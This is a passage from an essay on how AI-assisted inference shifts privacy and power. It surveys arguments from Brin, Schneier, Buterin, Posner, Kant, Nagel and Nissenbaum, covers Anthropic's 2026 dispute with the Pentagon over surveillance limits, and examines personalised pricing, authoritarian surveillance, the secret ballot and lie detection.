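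He also thinks openness can protect privacy. *In Defense of a Transparent Society* gives the example of a restaurant, where diners rarely eavesdrop on the next table because other people would see them leaning over. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, the room would seem more private, but a snoop could press an ear to the paper unnoticed.

The analogy is weaker for AI-assisted inference. Someone who asks an AI system to work out a stranger's employer from her old forum posts doesn't have to lean over, and the stranger will probably never find out. Estonia can tell people about searches of their records because officials make those searches in a system the state controls. Nobody keeps a log of who searches public posts, which anyone can copy and analyse at home.

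### Equal information and unequal power

The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the idea of mutual openness in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008). He gave the example of a police officer who demands to see a person's identification. The officer can use it to search police databases, create a record or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the person no comparable power.

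Schneier suggested thinking of a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them:

value of information = (amount of information)^(existing power)

He meant this figuratively, but invented numbers help show what follows from it. Suppose a citizen and a government agency each start with 10 units of information about the other, and new technology can raise this to 20. The citizen has an exponent of 1 and the agency an exponent of 2.

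| Who learns more | Value to the citizen | Value to the agency | Agency's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Only the agency | 10 | 400 | 40 to 1 |
| Both | 20 | 400 | 20 to 1 |
| Only the citizen | 20 | 100 | 5 to 1 |

Schneier is right that mutual openness leaves the citizen further behind than if neither side had learned anything, and Brin is right that it is still better than one-way surveillance. They disagree mainly about which rows of the table a society can choose.

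Schneier preferred the arrangement in the last row. He favoured forcing openness on governments because it narrows the gap in power between them and ordinary people, and he opposed forcing it on ordinary people because that gap would grow. He described the case of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo a sentence of seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges.

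Brin replied that Schneier had ended up praising a transparent society. He doubted that a society could expose only the powerful to scrutiny, since somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and the powerful would probably control that decision. He challenged Schneier to name a time in history when elites had let anyone stop them from watching others.

Brin also argued that citizens can increase their exponent. They can join campaign groups that pool their influence, and they can benefit when elites check one another, as when regulators take on companies. If a group raises the citizen's exponent to 1.5, then 20 units of information are worth about 89, and the agency's advantage under mutual openness falls from 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1.

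This is a good reply where independent institutions exist. Crespo's recording mattered because a court accepted it and prosecutors were willing to charge a detective. Brin wrote that judges "every time" threw out the arrests of people who had recorded the police, but he gave no figures. Such recordings would achieve little in a country whose judges answer to the police.

It is also hard to know whether the powerful are really being open. Boing Boing (2008) pointed out that the British tax authority had a special high-security filing system for the very rich, and asked why the rich wouldn't get a separate disclosure system too. Techdirt's *Transparency Isn't A Substitute For Privacy* (2008) argued that open government and citizens' privacy both limit what a state can do to people, so gaining one is no reason to give up the other.

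### Why Buterin changed his mind

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, once came close to agreeing with Brin. In a comment reproduced in moera-blog's *Vitalik Buterin on privacy*, he recalled thinking that in a well-run society it was "probably optimal that everyone sees everything". He had valued privacy technology mainly because it helped people get around silly rules and kept the government from being the only one that could see.

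Buterin gave several reasons for changing his mind. After reading the economist Robin Hanson and others on signalling, the things people do to influence what others think of them, he concluded that without privacy, signalling would take over people's lives. He had realised how much harm private citizens can do to one another without breaking the law, and had seen internet mobs get people fired for their political views. He also worried that hackers could steal any large central store of data, even one whose owners meant well.

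In an April 2025 post, *Why I support privacy*, Buterin called Brin's book the best version of the view that privacy was over, but thought it relied on two optimistic assumptions. The first was that world leaders would be mostly sane and well-meaning, so that abuses of power would be local and exposure would stop them. The second was that society would grow so tolerant that people would no longer need to hide their differences. He wrote that there was no major country where people broadly agreed that the first assumption held, and that tolerance had been declining.

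Buterin also thought AI had made the problem more urgent, because it makes centralized data collection and analysis much more powerful while people voluntarily share more. He argued that privacy lets people act without constantly wondering how governments, platforms or algorithms will judge them, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin calls for stronger privacy protections*.

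Buterin's second point goes further than Schneier's, because it would apply even if everyone had equal power. In Brin's restaurant, a snoop stops because other diners disapprove of snooping. But somebody who joins thousands of strangers in condemning a person's private life may be happy for everyone to see them do it. The argument assumes only that crowds are sometimes cruel or wrong, not that privacy is valuable for its own sake.

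### What access to inference depends on

In *Principled Privacy*, Berjon quotes a draft by the web standards body W3C: "asymmetries of information and of automation create commanding asymmetries of power". Cheap public AI reduces the asymmetry of automation, since anyone can now automate work that once required a team of analysts. It does less to reduce the asymmetry of information. To use an inference against someone, a person or organisation needs data, computing power, a capable model and a way to act on the result.

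The cost of computing is the smallest obstacle for a citizen who wants to watch the powerful, because there are so few powerful people. The AI profiles of computer scientists described earlier cost less than $3 each. At that price, a citizen could profile all 535 voting members of the US Congress for about $1,600. Profiling 270 million adults would cost up to $810 million, which a large government could afford but a campaign group could not.

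The data is much less evenly spread. A citizen can analyse speeches, company filings and satellite images, and an insider may leak something more revealing. A government has tax records and intercepted messages, and an employer has its staff's emails. The same AI model reveals more to those with more data to analyse, so making it available to everyone can widen the gap between what citizens and powerful organisations can learn about each other. But powerful organisations also produce large amounts of data about themselves, and a journalist who obtains 10,000 internal documents can now search them in an afternoon.

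Models have become widely available, but not on equal terms. A company that offers a model over the internet can refuse certain uses, charge more for the best version or supply a special one to a government. It can also see what its customers ask, which is a problem for someone investigating that company. People can avoid this by running an openly available model on their own computers, if it is good enough for the task.

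AI does little to spread the power to act on what it reveals. *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites a March 2025 Axios report that the US State Department had launched a programme called Catch and Revoke. The programme would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of sympathy with terrorism. A student could use AI to study the officials' posts just as closely, but would have no comparable power over them.

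An inaccurate inference can still be powerful. Berjon notes that machine learning is often weaker than people claim or hope, and that its power often comes from the responsibility people give it. If officials cancel visas whenever an AI system flags a post, a student who shared an article to criticise it could lose their university place. A citizen whose AI system wrongly flags a minister's statement as a lie can't impose a similar penalty on the minister.

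### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a model's maker could limit what a government infers about its own citizens. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

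In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the language.

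Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. For example, he wrote, the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". He argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up.

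Before Amodei refused, the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and wanted only to use the model for all lawful purposes. The Department also objected to a supplier setting the limits. According to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026), it insisted on the flexibility to make its own national security decisions.

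Both men could have been sincere. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, while Amodei was worried about a kind he believed was legal. If Amodei was right about the law, a contract allowing "any lawful use" would permit that surveillance, even if nobody at the Department was planning it.

The Department's refusal to accept Anthropic's limits is also weak evidence of what it intended. A department planning to analyse Americans' data in bulk would refuse, but so would one that just didn't want contractors to restrict it. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't have settled the matter, because Anthropic faced the commitment problem that Fearon described between states. It wanted a restriction that would still bind officials if they or their successors changed their minds.

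On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Amodei had complained that the government was making contradictory threats, because it threatened both to label the company a supply chain risk and to force it to drop its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which would treat Claude as essential to national security.

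Anthropic sued in two courts because the Department had relied on two legal powers. In late August, a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the Department had ample support for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

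On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it.

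The litigation is about how the government treated a supplier, so it may never settle whether officials can use AI to analyse purchased data about millions of Americans. One company can't prevent such analysis by refusing to take part, because the Department can use another supplier, and Amodei offered to help make the transition smooth. A refusal can slow the work and draw public attention to it, but it also leaves an important decision about citizens' privacy to a company they didn't elect.

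### Customers' plans and what they will pay

Companies have strong commercial reasons to infer what people intend. In 2018 The Intercept reported on a confidential Facebook document that advertised "loyalty prediction" to marketers. Facebook offered to identify people at risk of switching brands, so that advertisers could try to change their minds. These customers might not yet have made the decision that Facebook was predicting.

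Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientist who wrote the Bulletin article, argues that such predictions are profitable because the company can control what happens next. A bank that predicts who will repay can decide who gets a loan. He describes a ratchet, in which a company collects data to make inferences, then sells it to others who want to make more inferences, which creates demand for more data. He also warns that an accurate system may only be predicting how people like the customer usually behave. That can be enough to make money on average, even if the company is wrong about many individuals.

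The price a customer is willing to pay is closer to a secret, and buyers have long hidden it by pretending to be less interested than they are. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that pricing firms could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets to set individual prices. The staff relied partly on hypothetical examples, so their report doesn't establish how often shops do this.

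For example, a shop might pay $20 per item and have three potential customers, who would pay at most $90, $60 and $40. If it has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $60. It sells two items for a total profit of $80, the first customer saves $30 compared with the most she would have paid, and the third buys nothing. If AI lets the shop estimate each person's limit and charge $5 less, it sells three items, at $85, $55 and $35, and its profit rises to $115. The customers' total saving halves to $15, but the second and third customers are each $5 better off.

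The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found a similar pattern in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), using pricing experiments at ZipRecruiter, a recruitment company whose customers were businesses. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19% compared with charging everyone the best single price. Customers as a group would be worse off, but more than 60% would pay less.

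So inferring what people will pay can help those who have little to spend, while giving the company more of the total gain. The inference usually works in only one direction, because customers can't see the lowest price the company would accept. An AI shopping assistant could help them by comparing rival sellers, which limits what any of them can charge. Customers can also mislead the company, for example by abandoning baskets on purpose once they learn that this brings a discount.

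### What authoritarian rulers can learn

A ruler who punishes critics has a special reason to want AI that reveals what people think, because few will say it openly. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting what one wants because of social or political pressure. He used the idea to explain why almost nobody predicted the fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989, and later developed it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995).

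Kuran's explanation starts from the fact that protest is less dangerous in a crowd. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join. In his example, ten people have these thresholds:

0%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 100%

The first person protests whatever the others do, which brings the share to 10%. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so the protest stops there. Now suppose that a bad experience lowers the second person's threshold from 20% to 10%, a small and private change. That person joins, which brings the share to 20%, so the third joins, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting and a country that seemed stable has a revolution.

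AI that could estimate these thresholds would be valuable to the ruler, who could arrest or appease the second person in time. If everyone could see the estimates, they might hurt the ruler instead, because people would learn that many of their neighbours were also waiting for others to go first. Who can see the estimates therefore matters as much as how accurate they are. The thresholds aren't strictly intentions, since many people may not know what they would do until a crowd has formed.

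In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang finds that repression also makes such AI worse, a problem he calls the "digital dictator's dilemma". An AI system learns to recognise dissent from what people write, but people who fear punishment write less of what they think, so harsher repression makes the data less useful. Yang tested this with data on censorship in China and found that an AI censor was less accurate when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand.

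The system lost more accuracy during crises, when people began to reveal what they really thought. This is when a ruler most needs it to work. Yang found that collecting more data did not easily solve the problem, because additional posts by frightened people reveal little more about their opinions. Data from freer societies did help, so open discussion abroad can make a censor at home more effective.

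Other evidence suggests that surveillance strengthens these governments. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues studied Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition AI. They found that local unrest led to more purchases, and that the technology reduced later unrest. To separate its effect from other causes, they looked at weather that usually makes protests more likely, and found that such weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) found that digital surveillance in China led local governments to arrest more political activists and spend less on public services.

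These findings are compatible because the systems perform different tasks. A camera can identify someone at a protest even if she has never written what she really thinks of the government. A system that looks for hidden opinions in her posts works only if the posts reveal something about them. AI may therefore help an authoritarian government punish visible opposition while leaving it poorly informed about how much opposition remains hidden.

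Such a government might not need to know, because if people believe that cameras will identify anyone who protests, their thresholds for protesting rise and many who oppose the government will stay at home. They will also keep praising it in public, so surveillance that discourages rebellion can also encourage lying.

### More visibility, less responsibility

Watching the powerful is most useful when someone can be held accountable for what they did. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of United Nations University, argues in the university's September 2026 article *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* that AI could make accountability harder even as it makes other things easier to see. The article begins with people who profit from what others don't know, such as a seller who hides a car's accident. AI can compare the car's service history, insurance records and sensor readings, and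 find inconsistencies a buyer would miss. Inspectors who once checked a company's accounts every year may be able to check them continuously.

But organisations also use these systems to make decisions, such as which insurance claims to investigate. Marwala imagines a harmful decision that involves a model's developer, a data provider, an outside vendor and a manager. The developer blames the institution for how it used the model, and the institution blames the vendor. The manager says the algorithm made the recommendation, and the vendor points to the training data, so nobody seems responsible even though everyone took part.

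Marwala offers this as a warning and doesn't measure how often it happens. Large organisations were good at spreading blame long before AI. But the risk is greater when AI infers intentions, because people usually can't prove they have no secret plan. If a system labels an employee as likely to resign, for example, the employee has little evidence to challenge the label.

He recommends giving every high-impact system a named human or institutional owner, and letting the people it affects challenge its decisions. Having an employee approve whatever the machine recommends would not count as oversight. The same problem could weaken the Estonian arrangement that Brin admires. A citizen can ask an official why he opened her file, but if his only answer is that an AI system recommended it, she still doesn't know the reason.

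## What privacy protects besides wrongdoing

Suppose everyone had an AI system that could accurately reveal anybody's past, opinions and plans. Citizens could find out about officials as easily as officials could find out about them, which would answer some of the objections about unequal power. Liars and people hiding something discreditable would be worse off, but according to one influential argument, honest people would lose very little.

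### Posner's case against privacy

In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), the law professor Richard Posner argued that people "sell" themselves as well as their goods. He thought that a worker who hides a serious illness from his employer, or a man who hides his sterility from his fiancée, is much like a seller who misleads a buyer by not mentioning a house's hidden defect. Each gets better terms than he would if the other side knew the truth. Posner saw no economic reason for the law to help people hide such facts, and he thought others should be free to discover them. He later called such concealment "a species of fraud", in a passage quoted by Econlib (2005).

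Posner is right that one person's privacy can harm another. The fiancée may want children and not know that her partner can't have them. Privacy can also harm honest strangers. If a lender makes 100 loans of $1,000 and ten borrowers never repay, it has to charge the other 90 about $111 more each to cover the loss. If it could identify the ten in advance, the 90 would save that money.

Posner would still have protected secrets that reward useful work, from industrial processes to a hostess's recipe, and he opposed most eavesdropping. If Carl has a right to listen when Anna criticises him to a colleague, she will choose her words more carefully. Once everyone does this, Carl will learn little, and conversation will be slower and more formal. Posner therefore wanted to protect communications while leaving most facts about people open to discovery. He admitted that this division was too stark,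 since people also go to some trouble to hide facts.

AI-assisted inference weakens this compromise. Posner doubted that people would change how they live to avoid casual prying. But if Carl's AI system can work out Anna's opinion of him from the meetings she skips and the tone of her emails, she has to guard those as well as her conversations. By Posner's reasoning, that would make communication worse for everyone.

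Posner's argument also works best when people use what they learn sensibly. An employer who discovers that an applicant is pregnant may reject her even if she is the best candidate. His later article, *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, distinguishes wanting to conceal something for its own sake, such as not wanting strangers to see you naked, from fearing that others will use information against you. That fear can be reasonable even if you have done nothing wrong.

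### Leaving thoughts unsaid

Immanuel Kant imagined rational beings on another planet who could think only aloud, whether alone or in company. As Cohen (2008) explains in *Kant on Anthropology and Alienology*, Kant could not see how these beings would live in peace or respect one another unless they were "as pure as angels", even though they could not deceive one another. A dinner guest who thought the food was bad would say so, and a host who had invited him only for his money would say that too.

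Equal access to inference would not solve this problem, because Kant's beings already hear one another equally well. They might get used to it, and Cohen allows that their etiquette could change so that calling someone fat was no longer rude. But new manners would ease hurt feelings more than real conflicts of interest, because a guest who wanted the host's job would still announce it. Kant's conclusion is a conjecture about beings with human faults, and nobody can test it directly.

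Kant famously condemned all lies, but he did not think honest people had to say everything they thought. He also tolerated polite compliments, because everyone knows how to take them, so they deceive nobody.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel made a similar argument in his 1998 essay *Concealment and Exposure*, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes at length in *What Virtue Privacy?* In one of Nagel's examples, two writers meet at a cocktail party soon after one has harshly reviewed the other's book. Both know about the review, but they talk stiffly about real estate. If the injured writer said what he was thinking, they would have a row that neither could resolve. Nagel thought this kind of restraint lets people who dislike one another share a public life. "Civilization would be impossible if we could all read each other's minds," he wrote, in a line Mahon quotes in *Secrets vs. Lies*.

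But neither writer at the party has a secret, so they would learn nothing new from an AI system. Their conversation depends on both choosing not to respond to what they both know. They could still do this if AI inference were accurate, as long as people treated its results with the same tact. It would be harder if, say, every guest wore glasses that displayed the others' feelings, because an insult is hard to ignore when everybody can see that everybody else has noticed it.

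Hanson objected that the conflicts Nagel wanted to avoid come mainly from other social norms. If people expect a betrayed wife to leave her husband, a wife who would rather stay has to hide that she knows about the affair. Privacy lets people escape rules they publicly support, and those who expect to escape a rule don't mind making it stricter. Hanson thought he and Nagel could both be right, since privacy may mainly serve hypocrisy and still protect people from rules that have become too strict.

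### Room to rehearse

In 1959 the sociologist Erving Goffman compared everyday life to a performance. According to *Privacy, Power, and the Self*, he argued that people keep their composure and play a role "front stage", where others are watching, and relax "back stage". A teacher who stays calm with a difficult class may swear about it in the staff room, and then work out with a colleague what to try tomorrow. She isn't being dishonest in either place. Without a staff room she would have to perform all day, and her pupils might hear about every idea she rejected.

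People need privacy to form intentions. They often consider several plans, including some they would be ashamed to carry out, before settling on one. A woman who is unhappy in her marriage might look up rents, imagine telling the children, and decide to stay. If her husband's AI system alerts him on the first evening, he may react to a plan she doesn't have, and his reaction may persuade her to leave. A better system would tell him that she hadn't decided, but he would still know that she had thought about leaving.

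*Privacy, Power, and the Self* also describes Anna Funder's interviews with people who had lived under the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. Decades after the state collapsed, some still measured every word. The Stasi had roughly 90,000 full-time officers and 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or about one for every 59 people. The interviews are good evidence that surveillance can do lasting harm. But the Stasi could ruin the people it watched, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if equals could all read one another.

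### Telling different people different things

The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that people need privacy because control over information about themselves is connected with their ability to "create and maintain different sorts of social relationships" (quoted in Malloggi, 2017). Santa Clara University's *Why we care about privacy* illustrates this with the things people tell a friend but not an acquaintance, or a spouse but not an employer.

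For example, a man might tell his closest friend that he is afraid of becoming a father. Telling her shows trust because he could have kept it from her. If anyone could find out by asking an AI system, telling her would show much less. His dentist could also know as much about his fears as she does, so his relationships would become more alike.

Posner noted that some people delight in talking about themselves to a stranger on an aeroplane but are more reserved with friends and colleagues who could use the information. Closeness therefore depends on more than how much people reveal. Still, confiding in a friend means something partly because the friend could use the information against the person confiding. Inference would not take away friends' shared memories or years of mutual help, so Rachels's argument suggests only that friendships would lose one of their foundations.

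The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity, most fully in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). Under this theory, privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting where people shared it. Whether it fits depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. A patient may tell her doctor about a miscarriage in confidence, and the doctor may tell a specialist who is treating her. But the doctor violates her privacy if he tells her employer, even though she had not kept the miscarriage secret from everyone.

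This explains why "the information was already public" is often a poor excuse. Someone who complains online about her tram stop has published a clue to where she lives, but she didn't post it to help a stranger find her home.

The theory is hard to apply to inference, because an inferred fact may be one that nobody sent. When an AI assistant asks a hotel for a fridge for medical supplies, the request suits the setting. If the hotel then works out that the guest has diabetes, we have to treat that conclusion as new information and ask separately whether the hotel should have it.

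Existing customs can also be unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's objection that privacy can silence women and cover up abuse. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* recounts that marital rape was not a crime in most American states until the 1970s or 1980s, because the law treated marriage as a private matter. A wife therefore had privacy from the state but little from her husband. Nagel recognised this danger too, according to Gardner's review of *Concealment and Exposure and Other Essays*. Anyone defending privacy therefore has to ask who gets it and from whom.

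### Secrecy that institutions need

The secret ballot works because voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. Suppose a candidate's agent offers people $50 each for their votes. If everyone votes openly, he can pay only those who keep the bargain. If they vote in secret, anyone can take the money, vote for the other side and lie about it, so he has much less reason to make the offer. An employer who threatens to sack workers for voting the wrong way has the same problem.

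Voters are safe because they can give the agent or the employer whatever answer he wants, and nobody can check it. A right to stay silent would not protect them as well. The agent could refuse to pay anyone who wouldn't answer, and the employer could assume that silent workers had voted against him.

A lie detector could therefore undermine the secret ballot even if it couldn't infer anyone's vote by itself. Suppose the agent asks people after the election whether they voted as agreed, and pays $50 to those the detector believes. Suppose also that it is right 74.4% of the time about both liars and honest people, the average accuracy of text-based detectors in tests. A voter who kept the bargain can expect $37.20 and one who broke it $12.80, so keeping it is worth $24.40 more. Without a detector, keeping it would be worth nothing extra. By offering about $102, the agent could raise the difference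 to $50. The agent can tolerate the detector's many mistakes as long as selling a vote pays better than pretending to sell it.

Predicting votes from older data is less of a threat to the ballot. An employer who uses AI to guess workers' votes from their past posts can punish probable opponents. But how the workers then vote won't change his guess, so they may as well vote as they like. His threat would mainly discourage them from posting about politics.

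Other institutions rely on secrecy to get candid information. In the 1970s an American law gave students the right to read their letters of recommendation. Posner reported that most students waived it because they knew employers and universities would learn little from a letter the student could see. He also thought opening faculty meetings to the public would discourage the frank discussion people came to hear.

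In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen extends this to experts. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can explain why. If she has to justify every action to outsiders, she may follow a simple rule they understand instead of using her own judgement. Nguyen accepts that experts who work out of sight can also lie, cheat or act on prejudice. Openness would therefore catch some bad experts but make some good ones worse at their work.

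### Accept, penalise or ignore

The essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, published in 2026, argues that societies cannot ignore this technology for long, because governments will want it for urgent purposes such as preventing terrorism. It describes three ways to respond when AI makes hidden facts easy to discover, using sexual orientation as its main example:

- Acceptance. People know who is gay and don't mind. The essay's author, who is gay, recalls wasting hope on straight men and thinks such knowledge would have been useful.
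- Purging. People use the knowledge to exclude others, as when a boys' school expels its gay pupils. The author opposes that but would support an underground railway that used facial recognition to ban its most antisocial passengers.
- Pretend ignorance. People could know but act as if they didn't, as under the "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" policy.

As with lie detectors, an AI system that looks for a rare trait will often flag the wrong people. The essay describes a 2018 neural network by Wang and Kosinski that identified sexual orientation from dating photos with 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for people. The sample had equal numbers of gay and straight people. If the network were right about 80% of each group in a school where 50 of 1,000 boys were gay, it would flag 40 gay boys and 190 straight ones.

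The author likes pretend ignorance least but concedes that anti-discrimination law depends on it. A lender can often infer an applicant's race from information it may lawfully use, but the law still forbids acting on race. Lenders therefore have to check that a credit score built from lawful information isn't a substitute for race.

Germany's criminal records act is another example. It lets people who received a fairly light sentence say they have no criminal record, according to GÖRG's *Questions regarding past criminal investigation prior to employment*. Posner criticised a similar American law, which in 1978 stopped credit bureaus from reporting bankruptcies more than 14 years old and other bad news more than seven years old. He argued that such a ban made sense only if the old information was worthless to lenders. His test is too narrow, because a society may also want to give people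 a reason to start again.

Expecting people to act as if they don't know something becomes harder to enforce as AI makes private facts easier to infer. An employer who once had no way of learning about a conviction now has to choose not to look, and an applicant can't easily tell whether the employer looked.

### Does exposure breed tolerance?

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* argues that gay people gained acceptance partly because they had less privacy. As more people learned that they knew someone gay, being gay came to seem normal. The author expects AI to reveal that other harmless departures from social norms are far more common than they seem, and recommends becoming comfortable with them.

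The argument is plausible, but gay people often chose whom to tell and when. A man could tell his sympathetic sister first, then wait until he had a job and a home of his own before telling his hostile father. AI-assisted inference could reveal his sexuality to his sister, father and landlord on the same day. Gay rights groups also defended privacy while gay people were becoming more visible. As the essay acknowledges, they insisted on protecting patients' confidentiality during the AIDS crisis, even though this made it harder to stop the disease from spreading.

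Some people also needed privacy before they could be open. *Privacy, Power, and the Self* describes Mary Gray's research on young LGBTQ people in rural America, who used pseudonyms on the early internet to try out identities and found that they were not alone. If an AI system had linked their pseudonyms to their real names, some might never have found each other.

Another difficulty is that people can learn how common something is without learning who does it. An anonymous survey may change fewer minds than a friend coming out does, but it can show that one person in 20 is gay without identifying anyone or putting them at risk.

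Visibility has not protected other groups. A person's race is usually obvious, but that did not make white South Africans tolerant of their Black neighbours. Under apartheid, Black South Africans had to carry a book that recorded their employer and whether they could be in a city, and police could arrest anyone who failed to produce it. In British India, an 1871 law tried to classify and control people who did not conform to gender norms. The Hijra, a third-gender community, survived partly because officials never managed to catalogue them. During China's Cultural Revolution, crowds publicly shamed people in "struggle sessions".

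Hanson's account of norms may help explain when exposure leads to tolerance. If most people break a rule and can no longer hide it, they have a selfish reason to relax it. Suppose 60% of a town's voters have used an illegal drug and 5% are gay. Once everyone knows this, a majority would benefit from tolerating past drug use, but the gay voters would still depend on the goodwill of the other 95%.

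Tolerance can also be temporary. One reader of the essay objected that opinions people proudly share today may be taboo in 15 years. Someone who reveals a fact while it is safe cannot take it back if it later becomes dangerous, so even a tolerant society has some reason to let people keep secrets.

### Laws that expect to miss most offences

The essay also argues that governments would need to change laws that rely on catching only some offenders. If drivers routinely go 20 miles per hour over the speed limit, tracking every car would mean punishing them for behaviour that most people accept.

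Suppose a speeding fine is $200 and the police catch one speeding trip in 1,000. A commuter who speeds on 500 trips a year can expect to pay $100 a year. If every car is tracked and the law stays the same, the same driving would cost $100,000. To keep the expected penalty at $100, the government would have to cut the fine to 20 cents. It could instead raise the limit to the speed it wants to enforce.

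Better detection may arrive before the legislature acts. In the meantime, nearly every driver would be guilty, and officials could choose whom to prosecute, such as a journalist who had annoyed them. The essay proposes monitoring the people who use surveillance systems and punishing anyone who abuses them, which is close to Brin's remedy.

Old offences raise a similar problem. In James Halperin's novel *The Truth Machine*, a perfect lie detector leads the government to offer an amnesty for past crimes. Without an amnesty, a new detector would expose people to penalties that lawmakers set when they expected most offenders to escape punishment.

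### Lying and withholding

Most of these arguments defend people's ability to withhold information, not to lie. Nagel's two writers don't lie about the review, and the man who confides in his friend can keep the same information from his dentist without lying.

In *Secrets vs. Lies*, Mahon orders ways of handling information from volunteering more than the situation calls for to lying outright, with reticence and secrecy in between. A passenger who doesn't tell the stranger in the next seat what she earns is merely reticent, because the stranger has no reason to expect to be told. If she doesn't tell her husband, she may be keeping a secret. The philosopher Sissela Bok held that every lie needs a justification but some secrets don't. Mahon argues that keeping a secret may also be wrong without a good reason, though less wrong than lying.

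A society might therefore hope to give up lying but keep the right to stay silent. Harris's lie detector seems to allow this, because it tests only what people say and anyone can decline to answer.

German employment law shows why refusing to answer might not protect privacy. The country's Federal Labour Court found that an employer can take a refusal as a sign that an applicant is hiding something unfavourable. Applicants therefore have what amounts to a "right to lie" when an employer asks an improper question, according to The Star's *It's OK to lie in job interviews... sometimes* (2024). Taylor Wessing's *10 pitfalls when dealing with diversity and inclusion under German law* (2024) lists religion, sexual orientation and trade union membership among the subjects the right can cover. The right has limits, and a shop may ask an applicant for a cashier's job about convictions for property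 offences.

The German lawyer Bodenbach gives the example of a pregnant job applicant whose employer asks about pregnancy. If she admits that she is pregnant, she may not get the job. If she replies that the employer has no right to ask, he will probably guess why, so only a lie protects her.

Now suppose the employer has a perfect lie detector. He asks 100 women whether they are pregnant, and five of them are. If the other 95 all say no, the five who stay silent reveal that they are pregnant. If 45 of the 95 also refuse to answer, only one silent applicant in ten is pregnant, and an employer who rejects them all loses half his candidates. Silence can protect the five only if many women who are not pregnant also stay silent. But unravelling begins because each of those women could improve her own chances by answering.

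Banning the question may not be enough, because some employers ask it anyway. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency's *What employers (may) ask* reports a survey in which 39% of respondents thought employers could ask a female candidate whether she was pregnant, although German law clearly prohibits it. The secret ballot is a stronger model, because it stops even willing voters from proving how they voted. A ban on lie detectors in job interviews would likewise have to cover applicants who volunteered to take the test.

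People could therefore still withhold information after losing the ability to lie, but only where a rule stops others from demanding proof or enough people refuse to provide it. Neither is likely to help at home. If a husband asks his wife whether she is thinking of leaving him, and both know that she can't lie, he will probably take her silence as a yes.

With the AI systems of 2026, people are more likely to lose these powers in the opposite order, because the systems are much better at inferring settled facts than at detecting lies. An employer might infer an applicant's pregnancy from her purchases without asking her anything, so neither silence nor a lie would protect her. He could then reject her, say that another candidate had more experience, and probably get away with it.

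## Legal and technical limits on inference

An employer who works out from an applicant's purchases that she is pregnant hasn't collected any medical information about her. Privacy law mostly regulates collection. An organisation has to say what data it wants and why, and often has to get permission. These rules work well when people disclose the sensitive fact on a form, but this applicant only agreed to let a shop keep her order history. As the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, points out, she may not even know she is pregnant yet, so she could hardly have consented to reveal it.

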